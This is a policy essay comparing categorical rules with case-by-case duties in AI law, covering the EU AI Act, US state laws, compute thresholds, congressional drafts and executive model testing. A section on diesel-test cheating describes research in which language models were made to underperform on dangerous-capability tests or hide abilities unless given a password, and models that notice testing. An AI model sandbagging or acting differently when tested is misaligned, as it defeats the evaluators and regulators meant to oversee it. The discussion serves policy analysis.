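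The state comptroller's office reached a harsher conclusion about the city in an audit published in December 2025. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied on complaints and had received two in two years, partly because the city's telephone helpline was misdirecting calls, including most of the auditors' test calls.

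A duty to publish a report should be easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether the report is there. In New York, however, only the employer knew whether it owed a report at all. The law has faced postponement, narrowing and non-enforcement, but it remains on the books with its text unchanged. Its bright-line requirements, a yearly audit and a published result, didn't protect it from employers deciding in private whether it applied to them.

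### Other explanations

Late technical standards help explain the EU's delay, since companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks. Developers of general-purpose models had a substitute, a code of practice published in July 2025, and their duties began on schedule. But the lack of standards was partly a result of the type of rule. Unlike the ban on untargeted scraping, a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level depends on someone specifying in time what it requires. Missing standards are a weaker explanation for Colorado's delay, because its 2024 law pointed companies to existing frameworks, including one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in 2023.

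Compliance cost also explains some of the pattern. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent, to the price of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, not counting certification. Many companies thought this estimate was far too low. But lawmakers also softened the duty on staff knowledge, citing the burden on small firms, even though it was among the cheapest duties in the Act.

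That duty applied to every company that made or used an AI system, so breadth of coverage may matter more than the cost to each firm. The high-risk rules cover employers, banks, schools and hospitals, and Colorado's law covered businesses in most of the same fields. The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models affect only a few large developers and survived, although those developers have plenty of money for lobbying. The requirement that chatbots give a notice applies broadly but costs almost nothing, and it also survived. A provision seems to have been at risk when it imposed a noticeable cost on many companies at once, whichever kind of rule it was.

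By that measure, the bans were safe from the start. Untargeted scraping of faces was already unlawful under EU data protection law, according to the European Commission. By 2024, authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands had fined the American company Clearview AI about €90 million in total over its database of scraped faces. Few European employers had bought emotion-recognition systems. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so the bans did not cover the customers best able to resist them.

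When determined users opposed a ban, lawmakers weakened it before passing the Act. Police forces wanted live face recognition, so lawmakers added three groups of exceptions to the ban and a procedure for approving each use. Police also kept emotion recognition, which the Act classes as high-risk outside workplaces and schools. Opposition therefore seems to have shaped the form of the rules. If lawmakers had written every provision as a flat ban, the unpopular ones would probably have gained exceptions or failed in negotiation, and there would be no contrast between the two kinds of rule to explain.

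Authorities could enforce the bans from August 2025, but by early 2026 none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Responsibility is split among many bodies. In Ireland, a bill published in February 2026 would divide the bans among the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection authority. If the companies that sell banned systems are never fined, the bans could end up like New York's audit law, which is clearly written but has little effect.

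### Risk-benefit analysis or firm limits

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, thinks the AI Act contains too little case-by-case assessment. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the Act is less risk-based than its drafters claimed, because they fixed the categories in advance with limited evidence about which uses cause harm, and required companies to examine a system's risks but not to weigh them properly against its benefits.

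Leaving out benefits matters when software replaces a worse human process. Suppose a bank's staff wrongly refuse 5 of every 100 good loan applicants and its software wrongly refuses 3. An analysis of risk alone counts only the three people harmed. A risk-benefit analysis also counts the two others who now get a loan they would have been denied. If the bank keeps its staff because of the risk-only analysis, the rule requiring that analysis has made borrowers worse off.

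Ebers would keep the Act, and thinks the Commission can repair much of it through guidelines, technical standards and its power to change the list of high-risk uses. The 2026 amendment moved partly toward his position. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component because, they said, the old one covered more systems than the risks justified. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also thinks the Act regulates too much and is too demanding on high-risk systems, but she considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU only gave itself more time.

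Hartzog and colleagues have the opposite worry. They consider the "half measures" in their paper's title (transparency requirements, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles) useful but insufficient, because each is based on the assumption that somebody will use the system. For example, an audit can help a company make a face scanner equally accurate for every group, which also makes it a better tool for watching all of them. They would add firm duties on companies, such as a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold, and would ban some systems outright.

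These positions conflict most where one party's benefit is another's harm. In the loan example, the bank and its customers both gain from fewer mistakes, so Ebers's comparison works well. An employer who buys emotion-recognition software gains by learning what the staff would rather hide. A risk-benefit analysis would count that knowledge as a benefit, and the benefit would look larger as the software became more accurate. Ebers could reply that regulators should weigh privacy heavily, but they would then have to defend that weight for every product, against companies that know far more about their own systems.

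One difficulty with their proposal is that legislators draw firm lines mainly where few powerful buyers object. The AI Act's bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing fall well short of the complete bans that Hartzog and colleagues want. Police may still use emotion recognition, predict crime by location, and use software to support an officer's assessment based on facts. A campaign for complete bans might have achieved less than these partial ones did.

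Colorado complicates their view that duties of care last. Its duty of care for AI companies was removed before it took effect, and the remaining rules mostly require transparency, which they class as a half measure. The state's general discrimination law still applies to decisions made with software, and the 2026 act sets out how courts should divide the blame between the company that built the system and the company that used it. The Denver applicant can still sue the warehouse for discrimination, but has to find evidence without the impact assessment that the 2024 law would have required.

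## Regulating what AI can do or how it is used

Colorado's dropped duties and most of the duties the EU delayed are use rules, which apply because of what somebody does with an AI system, such as ranking job applicants. The EU's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models are capability rules, which apply because of what a model can do, however it is used. Legislators can write either kind as a categorical rule or as a case-by-case assessment, though people often talk as if use rules were flexible and capability rules rigid.

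Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, prefer to regulate how AI is used, partly because technical definitions catch harmless systems and miss harmful ones. They concede in a footnote that this is strictly an objection to rigid rules, not to laws about a particular technology. But they think the two usually go together, because officials want laws that are easy to administer and engineers write specifications in numbers.

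### One fraud, four rules

A scammer uses software to clone a man's voice from a video he posted online. The scammer then calls the man's mother, pretends to be him, and says he has caused a car crash and needs bail money. Legislators could try to stop this fraud with any of four rules.

| Trigger | Categorical rule | Case-by-case assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nobody may call people in a cloned voice without the consent of the person it imitates | Banks must take reasonable steps to stop callers with cloned voices from robbing their customers |
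| Capability | Nobody may supply software that can clone a voice from a minute or less of recording | Suppliers of voice-cloning software must satisfy a regulator that their safeguards against fraud are adequate |

Under the ban on calls, a prosecutor has to prove that the voice was a clone and that its owner had not agreed, but not that anyone lost money. Criminals can evade the ban by working from abroad or hiding who they are, as they already do with fraud laws. The wording should remain applicable as the technology changes because it doesn't depend on how the software works. In January 2024, a recorded call in a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on calls in an "artificial" voice covers AI clones. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists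 a newer bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, that would prohibit digital impersonation.

Under the duty on banks, the customer or the regulator has to show that the bank did too little, mostly from the bank's own records. Thieves could move to a payment app that the duty doesn't cover. The duty's wording would last, but what it requires of banks would change. In the 2010s several banks let customers identify themselves by voice, which seemed careful at the time. In 2023 a journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a clone of his voice, so a court might now call the same check careless.

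A regulator could enforce the ban on software just by testing the product, without waiting for a victim. But a supplier could avoid the ban by requiring 61 seconds of recording, which a thief can often find online, and anyone can download free cloning software from another country. The ban would also affect people with motor neurone disease who want to keep a copy of their own voice. It would probably age worst of the four. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its general-purpose model GPT-4o had, on rare occasions, imitated a user's voice unprompted. If many general-purpose models can clone voices, the ban would cover products that millions of people use for other things, and legislators would face pressure to narrow it.

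The licensing rule makes the supplier prove that its safeguards are adequate. A supplier might show that customers must read a random sentence aloud before it will clone their voice. A thief could try to fool that check with a clone made by another product. How well the rule lasts depends on whether the regulator has the staff to keep raising its standard for adequate safeguards. In 2025, Consumer Reports found that four of six voice-cloning products had no technical means of checking consent, so the regulator would have plenty to do from the start.

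The thieves are numerous and hard to find, but the main suppliers of software are companies with offices and bank accounts. A capability rule can therefore take effect before anyone makes a fraudulent call. This is the best practical argument for such rules, whether bans or licences.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers who want to regulate powerful AI models usually set a threshold on a proxy for what the models can do, rather than measuring it directly. The proxy is most often the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train the model. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 23 days and 10²⁶ in 231 days.

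The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. California, New York and a draft bill in the US House of Representatives use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

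These thresholds, like speed limits, are easy to check. A company can tell before it starts training whether the law will apply, and a regulator can check the answer without deciding how dangerous the model is. Wang and Barocas accept those advantages and point out that a threshold lets a government act before a harmful system exists. But they would use technical proxies only where laws about uses can't deal with the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the harms. They give nuclear safety as an example of a field that needs technology-specific rules.

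The number of operations is still only a stand-in. It doesn't show whether a developer trained the model on poetry or on virology.

### Why the lines drift

Ho and colleagues estimated in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

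The formula for the life of a performance argument also applies here. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings. At eight months per halving, a level of ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about 27 months, or between 17 and 47 months using Epoch's range. After four years at the eight-month rate, it would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below both thresholds.

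Developers can also improve a model after training it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts and access to tools. They estimated that most of them helped as much as training with five times the computing power, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. If a developer trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and then got a fivefold gain, the model would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, twice California's threshold, but its official count would still be about 4 × 10²⁵.

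California's law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning towards the total, but not the computing a model uses to answer questions. Letting a model work on a hard problem for an hour can make it much more capable than letting it answer at once. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also produce a capable model with relatively little computing. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered some distilled models for this reason.

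A fixed computing threshold also catches more and more models over time, some of them no longer remarkable, while comparable abilities appear in models beneath it. When President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, no known model had reached that number. Developers kept building larger models, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which rivalled leading American models, though Epoch AI estimated that its training used only about a third of the EU's threshold.

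Lawmakers have planned for this in different ways. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. In California, a state agency reviews the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The House draft would have a federal official recommend updates every year from 2028. An agency that can change a threshold quickly can keep it sensible, but it can also raise it until few companies remain above it, narrowing the law without a vote by legislators.

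Biden's threshold ended because President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, 15 months after Biden signed it, not because of either drift.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to hire auditors, to be able to shut their models down, and to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm such as mass casualties.

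Newsom objected that SB 1047's focus on the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Wang and Barocas make a related criticism of the bill's requirement that developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. They argue that this depends heavily on who uses the model and how, which the developer can't yet know.

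A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million line.

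New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. New York kept fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that also requires independent audits.

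Like Colorado, California and New York dropped the duties that required an outside judgment about safety and kept the duties to publish. They also kept the threshold, despite Newsom's criticism, which suggests that developers and governors cared more about what the laws required above the threshold than about where it was set. These laws use a categorical rule to decide who is covered, but mostly let developers decide what level of risk is too high.

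### Two drafts in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan decided to support the bill after Anthropic announced the cyber capabilities of its model Mythos.

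The draft uses the 10²⁶ threshold. It also excludes any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the states apply a revenue test only to the heavier duties. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had almost no revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold and owe no duties under the frontier rules.

The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write and follow a public framework. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day, including for failing to publish a framework.

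The auditors would check whether a company followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. The government could revoke an auditor's licence for losing its independence or using obsolete methods, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Companies would also choose their own auditors, which would give auditors some reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

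For three years, the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It would not displace laws on use and distribution. Three of the four rules on cloned voices would probably remain, since a state could still ban the calls, put a duty on banks or stop companies from offering the software. The licensing rule might be displaced if a regulator required a developer to train its model differently to meet the standard for adequate safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum expects similar disputes over chatbot laws. Whether a state law survives would depend on what it regulates, and a law on development would be displaced whether it set a bright line or a flexible duty.

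Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn the floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. In July the frontier-model provisions returned as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a duty of care. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors. Rozen could not determine what would count as reasonable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that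 the company could fight the decision in federal court. The proposal would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, but the negotiators had published no text that might define which models those were.

The House draft would mostly make companies report on themselves and hire a checker. The Senate proposal would give officials more power, but they would have to justify each use of it with evidence about a specific model, and the developer would know that model much better than they do. A company could also ask a judge to decide what "reasonable" means, as Stanko did in Montana.

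ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to senators on 16 September that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards, with independent audits and room for stronger state laws. But on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety were at a standstill. Senator Ted Cruz said a committee could act only after the November election. President Trump had also suggested that existing law was enough, so he might not sign a bill.

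### Diesel engines and the test

A regulator could test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid and restrict any model that scores too high. A threshold based on measured ability may address such a risk more directly than one based on computing, but it would depend on performance evidence, which changes fast. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024.

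A developer who argues that its model is too weak to be dangerous is making a performance argument, which, like any other, stops holding as the technology improves. Here, that hurts the developer rather than supporters of a ban. The developer also has an incentive to keep the model's test scores low without making it less useful, and engine makers show how this can be done.

US regulators limit the nitrogen oxides that diesel engines emit, and for a long time they checked compliance mainly by running engines through a standard sequence of speeds and loads in a laboratory. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash examine two episodes in which manufacturers passed the test but polluted on the road. In one, during the 1990s, makers of truck engines used software that kept emissions within the limit during the test but switched to a setting that saved fuel and increased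 emissions during steady highway driving. Seven manufacturers settled with the government in 1998, at a cost of about $1 billion.

The EPA responded with limits that applied outside the standard test, and began checking trucks, but not ordinary cars, on the road with portable equipment. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls up only during the test. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the limit of 0.07 grams per mile.

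Engineers at West Virginia University found the gap by driving diesel cars with measuring equipment in the boot, in a study paid for by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. The emissions limit had been clear, numerical and legally secure throughout. Coglianese and Nash conclude that regulators who set a required result depend on the quality of their test, and have to keep watching for products that do well only under test conditions.

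Software can be harder to check than an engine. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues got language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on other tests. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password, which is close to what Volkswagen's engineers built. A model that notices it is being tested may also behave differently without anyone intending it to cheat. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be undergoing a test.

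The remedies from diesel regulation carry over reasonably well. An inspector can vary the tests, keep some secret and watch how a model behaves once people are using it. The House draft would similarly let a federal official order an extra audit after a serious incident, and it could require auditors to revise their findings when a model showed unexpected abilities. These measures make cheating harder, but they also bring back the judgment that a numerical threshold was supposed to remove.

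### Uses, capabilities or companies

Regulating only uses has the longest legal tradition. As Wang and Barocas note, the law doesn't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Supporters of this approach also think a rule on general-purpose models has to be shallow, because the same model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code. The only features common to all its uses are technical ones, such as its size, that have little to do with any particular harm.

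Their example of how technical rules go wrong is the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted a technique called recombinant DNA. They report that seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. EU lawmakers had deliberately exempted those older methods, citing a long record of safe use, which makes the example less clear. But it fits the pattern of bisphenols and PFAS, in which companies respond to a precise definition by moving to whatever falls just outside it.

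A law that regulates only uses acts after someone has misused the technology. That is acceptable for a biased hiring tool, because a court can order compensation, but much less acceptable for a model that helps someone release a pathogen. Wang and Barocas accept this argument for catastrophic risks, so they are closer to supporters of capability rules than their general recommendation suggests.

A rule on how AI is used can block a use in advance if the user has to ask permission. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress categorically ban the federal government from using AI for certain purposes, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, and grant exceptions one system at a time. For each exception, officials would have to submit test results and planned safeguards, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary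 law. The institute admits that a gridlocked Congress might approve nothing. That would help the ban last, but it would also keep useful systems out of government and give presidents a strong reason to seek the ban's repeal.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a feature of the developer, such as its spending on AI research, should trigger regulation, rather than a feature of one model. Many of the risks come from how a company works, including how it protects its models from theft and what it does with models it hasn't released. A company trigger doesn't depend on counting the operations used in training, so more efficient training methods don't undermine it directly.

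The $500 million revenue threshold in California's law is partly a company trigger. It is easy to check against a company's accounts, but a small firm can build something dangerous cheaply, and a large one may earn its revenue from something other than AI. A company trigger also keeps the number of opponents small, as with the EU's duties on the largest models, but a new president or governor may be more willing to listen to those few.

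### A ban on listed traits

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning the most powerful AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sanders's office, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved (the "corporate death penalty").

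Some features should help such a ban last if it passed. Better AI would not weaken the reason for it, because its sponsors fear AI that is too capable. "No superintelligence" is also the kind of simple limit Schelling thought people could keep to without negotiating the details.

The definition makes an otherwise simple rule hard to apply. Officials would have to decide which humans to compare a system with, on which tasks, and how wide a range of tasks counts as broad. A system may do better than most people on law exams but worse than a child at folding laundry. The clause on easy modification closes a gap that a computing threshold leaves open, but a lawful model could then become unlawful when somebody else invents a better way to use it. Nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could disempower humanity.

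Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which opposes the bill, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the ban would immediately cover products that many businesses depend on, and those businesses would join the developers in seeking exceptions. A defendant could also challenge the definition as too vague. Montana's speed clause was struck down on that ground, even though its penalty was a traffic fine rather than prison.

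Supporters could reply that lawmakers have handled hard definitions before. The chemical weapons convention covers any toxic chemical that someone keeps for a forbidden purpose, so it also covered a nerve agent on none of its lists. The agency in the bill could write more exact criteria, which would probably make the law easier to defend in court. But each criterion would then be a test of ability and could have the same problems as the diesel tests.

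According to Reason, Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It would restrict a step in AI development, so inspectors could check the company's practices as well as its model's test scores. But developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for new models. The ban would therefore need to specify how much of that work people must still do, and any threshold, such as half, would differ only in degree from one slightly higher or lower.

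### Control without a statute

The US government began to control powerful models in 2026 without waiting for Congress to choose among these positions. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share new models with federal agencies before release, so the agencies can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

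On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

This is case-by-case control triggered by capability, with the burden on the company. Its advantages include that officials could act within days on a model no legislator had heard of, relent once they were satisfied, and look at each model instead of relying on a training threshold that could go out of date. It resembles the FDA's licensing of drugs in form, but the FDA works under a detailed statute, with published standards and a record that a court can review.

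The AI testing system has few of these protections. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. A developer can't easily prepare for a test whose criteria it doesn't know, and competitors can't tell whether officials treat them alike. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department acted against its models, so observers have reason to ask whether safety was the only issue, and there is no published standard that could settle the question.

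Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which makes this kind of control hard for a judge to annul. A president can abandon it much more easily. Ending Biden's reporting threshold took one public signature, but officials could stop testing models, or test them less carefully, without changing any text. Outsiders might not notice, because the government has kept the framework's details from the public.
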